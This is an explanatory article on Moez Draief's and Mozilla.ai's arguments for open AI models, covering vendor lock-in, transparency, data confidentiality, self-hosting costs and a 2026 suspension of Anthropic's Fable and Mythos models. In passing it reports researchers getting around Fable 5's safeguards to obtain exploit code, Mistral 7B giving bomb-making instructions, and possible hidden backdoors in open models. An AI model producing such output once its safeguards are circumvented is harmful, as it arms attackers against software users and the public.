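# Moez Draief's case for open AI models over dependence on closed providers

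## What Draief has argued, and where

Moez Draief is a computer scientist who in March 2023 became the first managing director of Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, created to build open-source AI tools. In that job he argued that people outside the big technology companies should be able to inspect, test and reuse the technology behind AI, and that those companies were gaining too much control over it. He has made this case in his own words only in a co-written magazine article and part of a parliamentary hearing, and much of what readers may attribute to him comes from Mozilla.

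Before taking the job, he spent ten years at Imperial College London, and The Org's *Moez Draief* also lists a visiting professorship at the London School of Economics from 2020 to 2023. In industry, he was chief scientist for AI at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, then global chief scientist at the consultancy Capgemini. In DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*, an interview from his Capgemini years, he predicted that advances in analytics would bring "many risks to our privacy, jobs and society". He mentioned data sovereignty as a topic that clients raised with him, but did not discuss open models.

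Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, announced the company in *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), with an initial $30 million from Mozilla. He wanted it to become "a real counterweight to the status quo". Its first two projects were to be tools that make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that do not misinform users.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

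A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and the terms used in this debate mostly describe who holds them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers connect their software to an API, an interface that sends each request to those servers and returns the answer. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was new when Mozilla.ai launched, is a closed model. Customers don't need special hardware or staff who can operate a model, but they never have their own copy of the model they depend on.

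Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An organization can then run the model on hardware it owns or rents, which is called self-hosting, or pay a hosting company to run it. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task. The developer may still keep the original training data and code secret.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights because it also requires the code and information about the training data. Few popular models come close to meeting it. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* lists Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Llama among the models whose makers release weights and disclose little else, and places OLMo and BLOOM closer to the full definition. (Mozilla's venture fund has invested in Armilla, an AI startup.) *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source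 Generative AI* (2024) makes finer distinctions, with a taxonomy of openness applied to 40 language models.

Armilla also argues that a company that wants to depend less on a supplier needs the model's weights and the legal right and technical ability to run, adapt and move them. It does not need to be able to rebuild the model from scratch. A researcher who wants to know what went into the model, however, needs the data and the code. Draief argues for both less dependence and more transparency, which require different amounts of openness.

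### The case in March 2023

Draief's case first appeared in Fortune on March 22, 2023. In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) begin by objecting that companies were rushing to build systems like GPT-4 into search engines and apps that reach billions of people. They say these companies were skipping questions that critics had been asking for a decade about whether the systems are biased, whether they will hurt people, and whether someone will weaponize their ability to generate convincing lies. They expect AI to worsen the harms of the previous era of technology, including monopolies, misinformation and regional imbalances of economic power.

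Their main charge is that the large platforms, which had supplied the computing power and much of the money behind most of the new models, were now rolling out cloud services "designed to lock up the market" for what startups would need to use those models. If the plan worked, changing course later would be "nearly impossible". The article gives no market shares or prices and names none of the cloud companies, so the charge is more asserted than demonstrated. Open weights would also only partly solve the problem, because a startup can choose an open model and still rent the machines to run it from the same few companies.

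The remedies fit that diagnosis. One is a personal AI that deals with social networks, shops and government offices on its user's behalf, handles mundane tasks and summarizes whatever needs a decision. Surman and Draief want it to be "owned by each of us and run by trusted third parties", never by the companies or governments it negotiates with. Their concern is conflicts of interest, because an assistant that bargains with a shop should not belong to the shop. This argument doesn't strictly require open weights, and they don't specify who would count as a trusted third party.

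They imagine a decentralized, cheap, low-carbon cloud platform for hosting. Its owner might be a network of small companies on every continent, or a cooperative of the app developers and designers who make their living on it. They also want Western governments to build publicly funded research clouds, so that researchers, startups and nonprofits could attempt projects as large as those at the dominant companies.

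An open-source toolkit is central to this plan. Anyone could use it to add AI that is "trustworthy by default" to whatever they are building. Startups might contribute recommendation engines that follow users' wishes instead of maximizing engagement. Mozilla had begun working with researchers on algorithms to help people notice when an AI is hallucinating (stating falsehoods fluently) or being deceitful, and app makers could install these alongside ChatGPT. Mozilla.ai would start with tools that add a "trust layer" on top of existing large language models.

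Surman and Draief want to open up the tooling and infrastructure around AI models. They do not tell organizations to abandon closed models, and a layer on top of ChatGPT would leave ChatGPT in use. They give the dominant companies a part in the solution, "but only a small part". The article does not mention weights or claim that open models are cheaper than closed ones or as capable.

Draief put his name to the whole article, but outsiders can't tell which sentences he wrote. Surman chaired the board of the company Draief was about to run, and the article doubled as the company's launch announcement. It shares a good deal with Surman's own launch post, including the comparisons with the early web browser and the iPhone.

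### The turn to open language models

Mozilla announced the company before its plan was ready. By Surman's later account, Mozilla's leaders had been preparing it for almost a year, and he rushed to announce it as public interest in AI grew. Draief then took the company more or less back into stealth while he worked out what to do next.

The company then worked on open language models. According to *Open Source in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a post on its blog, the staff spent the first year mainly on methods for evaluating and fine-tuning large language models. They built a framework for both, lm-buddy, and in early 2024 began a platform on which developers and organizations could develop, deploy and evaluate such models independently. They also contributed to other people's projects. For example, they changed a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI so that it could score a fine-tuned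 model running on the user's own server, without calling an outside API. Such testing matters because an organization thinking of replacing a closed model first has to find out whether the replacement can do the job.

This differs from building a trust layer over ChatGPT and is much closer to the position people now associate with Draief. The post is company material, though, and his name does not appear on it.

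### How open, and for what purpose

Draief made his fullest statement in his own words on November 8, 2023, in evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, during its inquiry into large language models. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he rejected the choice between open and closed at the outset. He spoke of "a gradient of openness" that would let industries and individuals choose proprietary or open-source models. He said a developer can separately open up the training data, the training process, the model and its weights, and the evaluations that show how well it performs.

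Baroness Fraser, a committee member, pressed Draief for the minimum a model must meet to be called "open", but he would not give one. When she suggested source code and training data as essentials, he replied that developers could "open them without making them available", by describing them in detail or offering an API that lets outsiders examine them. "More open is better," he added, "but there are limitations to how much we can open things."

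This is a looser standard than open-source AI, and in one respect looser than open weights. A company that keeps its model closed but lets researchers query the training data counts as more open on Draief's scale, even though its customers depend on it as much as before. He had some excuse for being vague, since Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the same hearing that no specific definition of open source existed for language models. Still, a government department or company would struggle to turn his testimony into a purchasing rule.

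He was firmer about why openness helps. He said fewer problems come to light if "a few engineers in a certain part of the world" define safety. Open source lets many people examine a system, try it in varied settings and supply fixes. He wanted continuous testing after release, involving users and regulators, because some companies' models appear safe but quickly lose their guard rails in deployment, and outsiders cannot find out why.

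Two other witnesses questioned this argument. Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of the AI auditing firm Holistic AI, relayed an objection he had heard from clients and vendors. They said that developers had long shared facial recognition models openly on the code-hosting site GitHub, and that academics had documented the models' racial, gender and age bias, but nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, doubted that people learn much from raw access to a model. He wanted the right information, such as whether the training data match the setting where the model will be used, rather than two billion weights to look at.

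Koshiyama's example is the more damaging because Draief's argument depends on both inspection and repair, and in that case inspection worked but repair did not follow. But Koshiyama also told the Communications and Digital Committee that in his own audits open-source models had generally been much easier to examine, because the auditor did not have to negotiate with a vendor's developers and IT staff. On that evidence, openness makes problems easier to find, but someone still needs a reason to fix them.

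Draief's argument about competition drew partly on his experience of using the big companies' published tools in his research and in building AI products for British businesses. He said those companies had all been growing more closed since the previous year's race began. He thought Britain had a particular stake in reversing this because it has no technology giants of its own. When asked for an example, he named scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning methods from American and French academics that many British firms and public agencies use.

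Draief acknowledged that scikit-learn belongs to an older generation of technology, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. Academics could write that library without a data center, but training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialized chips at up to $30,000 each, according to *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 Mozilla paper by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues. Open language models therefore depend on someone with a lot of money deciding to give the weights away, and Draief did not tell the Lords why such a company would keep doing so.

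Draief did not oppose testing before release, but he worried that if it became "an extremely onerous process", only the few companies able to pay for it would stay in the market. The committee shared some of that concern in its February 2024 report. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. It also warned of British dependence on overseas technology firms. Draief appeared in the inquiry's eighth evidence session, so tracing those conclusions to him would be a stretch.

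### Mozilla's position in 2024

*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* presents the institutional version of the argument. It updates a 2020 white paper and lists Draief as a contributor, not as one of its five authors. Surman and colleagues write that the industry moved toward closed technology within a few years, as leading companies stopped publishing papers and began selling API access. They say big technology firms invested in OpenAI and Anthropic to control the field and strengthen their own cloud businesses. They compare this to the late 1990s, when Microsoft nearly monopolized the web browser and Mozilla responded with Firefox.

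In the paper, openness and competition support each other. Smaller firms can build on shared models and tools, which makes it easier for them to challenge the incumbents. Closed systems shut out independent researchers and make it harder for the public and regulators to hold anyone to account. The same reasoning appears in the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, which Mozilla and more than 1,800 signatories issued in October 2023.

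Surman and colleagues concede that open source does not by itself produce trustworthy AI and that corporations can capture it for their own ends. They say open models will not reach the mainstream until they are easier to use, more effective and more trustworthy. They also bring up an awkward case, Mistral 7B, which the French startup Mistral released in September 2023 without content moderation filters. Users could get it to give instructions for making bombs, and Mistral's founder said safety was the job of the people who build applications.

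The paper also comes closest to advising builders to switch. It goes further than the Fortune article by urging them to take advantage of open-source language models "instead of reaching for the most well-known proprietary models". But it also summarizes a written statement to a US Senate forum in which Mozilla asked for an environment where both open and closed models could flourish.

The company's words are easy to confuse with Draief's. For example, Surman and colleagues report that Mozilla.ai's evidence to the Lords stressed the need for more government investment in infrastructure and the market failures that keep smaller players from getting computing resources such as GPUs, the chips that run AI. In the transcript of the hearing, Draief discusses competition, the cost of testing and Britain's need for people who can build and test models, but he says nothing about GPUs or public computing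 power.

### After Mozilla.ai

Draief left Mozilla.ai between May 2024 and March 2025. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced Nabiha Syed as its executive director on May 15, 2024, and Surman's post for the foundation about her appointment still lists Draief among Mozilla's senior leaders. A later Mozilla announcement lists Jane Silber as the top executive of Mozilla.ai, with the search for a permanent chief executive still under way. John Dickerson took that job in mid-March 2025, and the company's commercial products came after Draief had left. In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), Dickerson describes the company at its launch as "more of a pure R&D lab" and his own task as turning it into a business with revenue.

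Draief is now a partner at the consultancy Bain & Company in London, where he advises technology, telecommunications and healthcare companies on AI. Bain says in his profile that he "founded and led" Mozilla.ai. He did lead it, but "founded" is generous, since Mozilla's leadership had planned the company for almost a year and supplied the money. The profile contains no view on open or closed models, and his known statements on the question all date from his time at Mozilla.ai.

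Secondhand quotations attributed to Draief may not be his. The phone news site Know Your Mobile, for example, credits him with lines from Surman's launch post.

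## Lock-in, transparency and control of data

### How customers become dependent

In the Fortune article, Draief and Surman warned that startups would build on a few companies' cloud services and then be unable to switch providers. They did not explain how this happens, but the process is fairly ordinary.

A developer can get a prototype working in minutes with a single call to a closed provider's API, because the provider supplies the hardware, model, monitoring and billing together. Mozilla's strategy for 2026, *Owners, not renters*, concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use, and its author admits picking them for late-night side projects.

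Developers become more dependent on a closed model as they build a product around it. They rewrite their prompts until the model answers them well, and another model may respond differently to the same wording. They adopt the provider's tools for searching files or running agents, which may not work with anyone else's models. If they fine-tune the model, the tuned copy usually stays on the provider's servers. To switch, they have to rewrite the prompts, replace the tools and repeat the tests, often while customers are using the product. Meanwhile, the provider can raise its prices, retire the model, or update it in ways that break existing prompts.

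Downloadable weights solve part of this. The customer's copy stays the same until the customer changes it, and the developer cannot take it back. If a hosting company raises its prices, the customer can move the same model, including any fine-tuning, to another host. But prompts tuned to one open model are no easier to move to a different model than prompts tuned to GPT-4. A model that never changes also falls behind newer ones, so most customers will have to migrate eventually, though with their own copy they can choose when.

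People who run models at home seem to value this stability. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, reports that its members like being able to work offline and avoid unannounced updates that change a model's behavior. But they are enthusiasts, so their views are weak evidence of whether a typical business would find these benefits worth the extra work.

### The Mythos suspension

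In June 2026 customers of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suddenly lost access to a closed model, Mythos, when the US government acted to suspend it. Surman (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Mozilla President*, wrote that the action had "unnerved governments and companies around the world". He took it as a sign of how easily one government could cut off technology that others use.

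Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

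Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate because, in its tests, weaker models could do the same. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, the day after Surman's article appeared. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and work on standards for later models. Fable returned on July 1 after 19 days offline.

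Surman is right about the danger, although he names Mythos and the model most customers lost was Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers in allied countries, some in government, got no warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The episode is weaker evidence of lock-in. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have built much around it, and they could return to an older Claude model or go to a competitor. A government also cut them off, whereas Draief and Surman had warned in 2023 about companies. An open-weight model on a customer's own servers would have kept running, but so would a second closed provider's API. The advantage of open weights would be clearer if the US government gave the same order to several American companies at once.

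### Chips, clouds and Chinese weights

Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised this objection in Nature in 2024. *Open AI in the Wild* summarizes their argument: even the most open models are inaccessible without computing power on the scale of a data center, and a few companies own most of that power.

The figures support them on concentration. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China account for about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. The European Union hosts 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75 percent, according to the think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, submitted to an EU consultation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a division of the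 world into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips only for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Mozilla does not dispute the problem, and *Owners, not renters* calls compute "the choke point".

How much this matters to a customer depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Mozilla says that models of this size, tuned for specific tasks, already run on hardware that organizations own. So the objection applies very strongly to anyone who hopes to train a leading model, fairly strongly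 to anyone who wants to run the largest open ones, and only weakly to a clinic or town council with a narrow task.

Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think most countries can gain control over how they run and deploy models, but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders. Open weights also help a customer that rents its hardware, because it can move the model to another cloud. However, if all the clouds it can use are American, it is still exposed to an order like the one in June.

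Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, dominate the use of open weights, and CFG says that for Europe, adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The French company Mistral offers an alternative, but CFG puts its models 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

"Substitutes" is too strong a word for a model the customer has already downloaded. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen in a German ministry, and if the ministry runs it on an isolated server, Alibaba cannot see what officials type. The ministry still depends on Alibaba to publish the next version, and is exposed to whatever Alibaba put into the current one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as a hedge for smaller countries, but warn that the hedge is "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed".

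### What outsiders can learn about a model

Draief argued for transparency on the grounds that more people can find and fix problems in an open system. Surman now makes the stronger claim that anyone can "look under the hood" of open-source AI and that this transparency can make AI safe and accountable by design. How much people can see depends on what the developer has released.

A researcher who has only a model's weights can still record what happens inside the model as it answers a question, change parts of it, or retrain it and see what difference that makes. Closed providers rarely let outsiders do this. Just reading the weights reveals almost nothing, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers.

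Auditing a model's behavior means giving it many inputs and checking the answers. People can do this with a closed model, as long as the provider allows it and doesn't change the model halfway through. Access to the weights makes auditing easier, because an auditor can keep one version fixed and others can repeat the tests. But auditors find only the problems they test for. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build a more open AI search system, gives the example of a Chinese model that might deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Researchers can retrain such a model to answer accurately, but passing the tests afterwards does not prove that it is free of other unwanted behavior or hidden backdoors.

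Outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct a model's training data from its weights, so they mostly have to rely on the developer to tell them what it learned from. This also weakens behavioral audits, since a model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies scored adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests.

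Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which Surman wrote in August 2026, presents a framework for describing these differences. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics organized. It separates a system into its data, code, weights, documentation and other parts, to assess how the openness of each affects who can inspect, use or build on it. On this view, safety also depends on the filters, moderation and setting in which people use the model.

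The framework is close to the "gradient of openness" that Draief described to the Lords in 2023. Neither sets a correct level of openness, which Surman says is deliberate in the framework's case. The framework would help a buyer describe what a developer has withheld, but the buyer would still have to decide how much withholding to accept.

The transparency index shows that developers of open-weight models withhold a lot of information. Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 points covering what they disclose about how they build a model, its properties and risks, and what happens once people use it. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although changes to the criteria make the two years hard to compare. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

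IBM and AI21 Labs, which release the weights of their main models, averaged 81 on the index. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The index's group averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose main models are closed, averaged about 40. Meta had the highest score of six long-running participants in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

The index measures what companies disclose, so it misses what researchers can discover by experimenting with the weights. Companies that put effort into reporting also score higher, and Wan and colleagues had to gather the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that releasing weights makes a developer transparent in other ways.

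### One confidential document, two routes

Draief said less about data than about competition or safety. His closest argument, made with Surman, is for a personal AI that belongs to its user. Businesses have a more basic concern about who can read what they give to a model.

Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a confidential merger agreement. It could send the document to one of Anthropic's most capable models on the standard terms, or run an open-weight model on a server in its own office.

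| Step | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the firm's own server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending the document | The firm's staff and software can read it. Network companies carry it in encrypted form. | The firm's staff and software can read it. It stays on the firm's network. |
| Writing the summary | The provider's or its cloud partner's servers process the readable text, and safety filters scan it. | The firm's server processes the text. Its administrators could read it. |
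| Keeping records | The provider stores the document and summary for at least 30 days. | The firm decides what to store and for how long. |
| Checking for misuse | Automated systems scan the records, and the provider's staff may look at what they flag. | Nobody checks unless the firm arranges it. |

Closed providers offer contracts to limit this exposure. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Some customers also had zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or answers.

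Anthropic changed those terms when it released Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that the new 30-day retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud. The old terms still applied to older models, so a law firm could keep its privacy by not using the new one. Anthropic argued that it had to store data because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. That explanation is reasonable, but the change still fits Mozilla's warning that "the landlord can change the terms anytime".

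They also got some of what they wanted back. By early September Anthropic had worked on a new arrangement with more than 100 customers and had consulted every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and have their own staff review whatever the automated systems flag. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. A small law firm can benefit from these terms, though it probably could not have negotiated them alone.

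Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall, and its *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models in the meantime. Anthropic can modify or withdraw that offer, and its real-time filters apply either way. Even when the firm holds the records, the document still has to pass in readable form through servers the firm doesn't control. The firm can sue if the provider breaks its promises, but it can't easily check that the provider is keeping them.

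With its own server, the firm no longer has to rely on those promises, but it has to handle security itself. It must install updates, limit who can log in, protect and delete records, watch for intruders, and check downloaded files for malicious code. CFG notes that open-weight models don't come with the safety tools or compliance systems that closed providers include with theirs. Most European organizations would have to hire engineers, who are already scarce, or combine products from several suppliers. A neglected server at a law firm could easily be less secure than Anthropic's.

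Open weights let the firm decide where the document goes, but they don't keep it private by themselves. If the firm paid a hosting company to run the open model, it would lose much of the benefit, because the host could read the document much as Anthropic could. If the firm let the model search the web, the search terms might reveal who is buying whom.

### From open models to the ability to switch

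Mozilla.ai's more recent products let customers keep using closed models. Its any-llm library lets developers switch between providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, by changing one setting. On its home page, *We're building a future where AI works for you*, the company presents Otari as a single open-source layer for routing requests "across providers, without vendor lock-in".

An application sends its request to Otari, which routes it to a model according to rules the customer sets. The customer can run Otari on its own servers. The law firm might use such a router to keep merger agreements on its own model and send routine questions to a closed one. A company that had a router on June 12 could have redirected its Fable requests that evening.

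In *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, Mozilla.ai argues that customers should own the system around their models, including the rules for choosing a model, the tests and the backup plans, because it outlasts any single model. If a customer rents a closed router instead, the router's owner may raise prices or sell the business, forcing the customer to migrate in a hurry. The post adds that AI coding agents have made source code more useful, since a company can ask an agent to explain or modify software that its own staff don't have time to study. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this argument and gives no figures for what such migrations cost, but the argument fits how dependence builds up.

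The post accepts that businesses will keep renting from companies like Amazon, and that not everyone needs to host everything. The "open source" in its title refers to the router's code, so a customer could follow all of its advice without ever using an open model.

A router does not remove all the work of switching, because prompts may still need rewriting and someone has to test the replacement in advance. It also doesn't improve transparency, because a customer choosing among five closed models still doesn't know what data any of them was trained on. If the customer uses all five for confidential work, more companies will handle its documents.

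Draief had left before Mozilla.ai launched these products, so the argument is the company's, not his. It is still compatible with his evidence to the Lords, in which he wanted industries to be able to choose between proprietary and open-source models. CFG similarly advises European governments to keep their options open and avoid depending on any single provider, but it doesn't insist on open models where closed ones are much better. For a customer who follows that advice, an open-weight model is mainly a backup, most valuable if several closed providers become unavailable at the same time.

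## Cost and performance

Draief said little publicly about cost. He and Surman asked in Fortune for cheap hosting infrastructure, and Surman, not Draief, said he hoped Mozilla.ai would make open models cheaper to use than OpenAI's. Mozilla has since made price and performance a large part of its case for open models.

### When self-hosting pays

An API customer pays for each token and pays nothing when idle. An organization that hosts its own model pays for hardware and staff every month, however little it uses them, plus a small amount for each token. Call the fixed monthly cost F, the API price per million tokens p, and the self-hosted cost per million tokens c. At a volume of V million tokens a month, the API bill is pV and the self-hosting bill is F + cV. The two are equal when

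V = F / (p − c)

Below that volume the API is cheaper, and above it self-hosting is.

One comparison is between GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's closed model for everyday work, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a customer sends three tokens for every one the model writes, the average price is $4 per million tokens.

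The self-hosting costs in this example are assumptions. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning about 3 trillion parameters, so it needs many chips. Suppose the customer rents 16 AI chips around the clock at $3 an hour each, or about $35,000 a month, and pays $10,000 for half of an engineer's time. Storage, monitoring and other costs that grow with use add $0.25 per million tokens. The break-even volume is then 45,000 / (4 − 0.25) = 12,000 million, or 12 billion, tokens a month. A company that spends less than $48,000 a month on Sol would lose money by switching.

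Hardware prices vary a lot. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that India offers AI chips at a subsidized 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. If those chips were powerful enough, a price of 75 cents an hour would lower the break-even to about 5 billion tokens, and the half-time engineer would cost more than the hardware.

The result also depends on how busy the chips are. If these 16 could process 40 billion tokens a month at full load, the bills would be:

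| Tokens per month | Share of capacity | Self-hosting bill | Sol bill | Self-hosted cost per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 billion | 100% | $55,000 | $160,000 | $1.38 |
| 12 billion | 30% | $48,000 | $48,000 | $4.00 |
| 4 billion | 10% | $46,000 | $16,000 | $11.50 |

An office tool that runs at full capacity from nine to five, Monday to Friday, is in use for only 24 percent of the week. In this example, it could break even only if the customer could stop paying for the chips at night.

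API prices also keep falling. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly three each year. If Sol's price fell by two-thirds, the break-even would rise to about 41.5 billion tokens, more than the 16 chips could process. Hardware and open models also get cheaper to run, so falling API prices are a bigger risk for a customer who buys chips than for one who rents them by the month.

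For easy work, a closed model much cheaper than Sol is already available. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI priced its smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, which averages 20 cents. Self-hosting K3.1 Pro would cost more at any volume, because its running costs alone are assumed to be 25 cents. A small open model would be a fairer comparison. With one $3 chip, the same half-time engineer and running costs of 5 cents, it would still break even only at about 81 billion tokens a month, which is probably more than one chip could handle.

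### Renting an open model

A customer can also pay a hosting company by the token to run an open model. The host spreads the fixed cost over many customers, so the problem of idle chips mostly disappears.

Competition between hosts doesn't guarantee low prices, though. In October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. With the same mix of input and output, the host Relace charged an average of $3.74 per million tokens and Wafer $4.28, which is about what OpenAI charges for Sol. Service varied more than price. Relace produced 150 tokens a second but had been available only 90 percent of the time, while InferenceNet was reliable but took 58 seconds to start answering and then produced 7 tokens a second.

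Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot itself charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Sol costs the same as K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs four times as much, at $8 and $40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Renting K3.1 Pro instead of Astra therefore saves a lot of money, but there is no saving if Sol would be good enough.

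Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens to do the same work. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis reports that the model generated 150 million tokens on the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. The cost of a finished task is therefore a better basis for comparing models.

These prices fit poorly with a popular estimate of the savings from open models. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found open models 87 percent cheaper to run and calculated that moving suitable work to them could save about $25 billion a year. According to ITPro, they used data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, where closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Mozilla's July report gives almost the same savings, $24.8 billion, and similar usage figures for May to September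 2025. The estimate probably reflects that year's prices, and an average over many open models is a poor guide to the best ones. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model.

### One model, one GPU, one day

While Draief was running Mozilla.ai, the company helped produce some early evidence on another cost, that of adapting an open model to new tasks. In November 2023 it joined Microsoft, AWS and Lambda Labs in sponsoring a challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams had 24 hours to fine-tune an open model on a single GPU, either an Nvidia RTX 4090, mainly a gaming card, or the more expensive A100. At $3 an hour, 24 hours on one GPU costs $72.

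According to Mozilla.ai's *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, teams had to start from an approved base model and train it on open data that wasn't generated by a language model. A bot scored entries on known tests, and the organizers then ran hidden ones. The final score was a geometric mean across tasks, so one very bad result could drastically lower the score of an entry that did well on everything else. All the teams therefore tried to build models that could handle unfamiliar tasks.

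Many entrants used Meta's Llama 2, and models based on Mistral 7B and Qwen also performed well. Many saved computing power with methods such as LoRA, which trains a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Choosing the training data by hand proved extremely important, so good results took people's time as well as computing power.

Mozilla.ai had to check that entries followed the rules, repeat the training for some of them and test the results. Teams submitted their software in containers, packages meant to run the same way on any machine, but the staff still struggled to reproduce the models. One container had grown to 100 gigabytes because it held several versions of the training data. One evaluation stopped halfway because a server supplying data for a summarization test was down. Different software libraries also calculate the same benchmark in different ways.

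The contest ranked entries against each other, so its results don't show how close any of them came to GPT-4. They suggest that small teams can afford fine-tuning, and that the $72 is a small part of the total cost, which also includes selecting the data and checking the result.

### How far open models lag

Mozilla (2026) announced in July that the performance gap between open models and systems like ChatGPT and Claude had "narrowed to just 3%". According to Shrivastava, the gap in Mozilla's report was 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, close to zero in February 2025, and 3.3 most recently. The gap had narrowed since early 2024 but widened since February 2025.

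The 3 percent is also an odd measure of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figures, 3.3 and 0.5 percent, and takes them from Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, had 1,454. The difference of 49 points is 3.3 percent of Claude's rating, but only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 2 percent without changing how the models compare. Under the usual chess formula, a 49-point lead means voters prefer Claude about 57 percent of the time.

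According to TWiT's *The Future of Open Source AI*, an AI-generated summary of a podcast, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said open models had nearly caught up with closed ones in around 80 percent of typical uses, such as handling email and schedules, but closed models were better at complex tasks and long autonomous work. The summary doesn't explain how he arrived at 80 percent.

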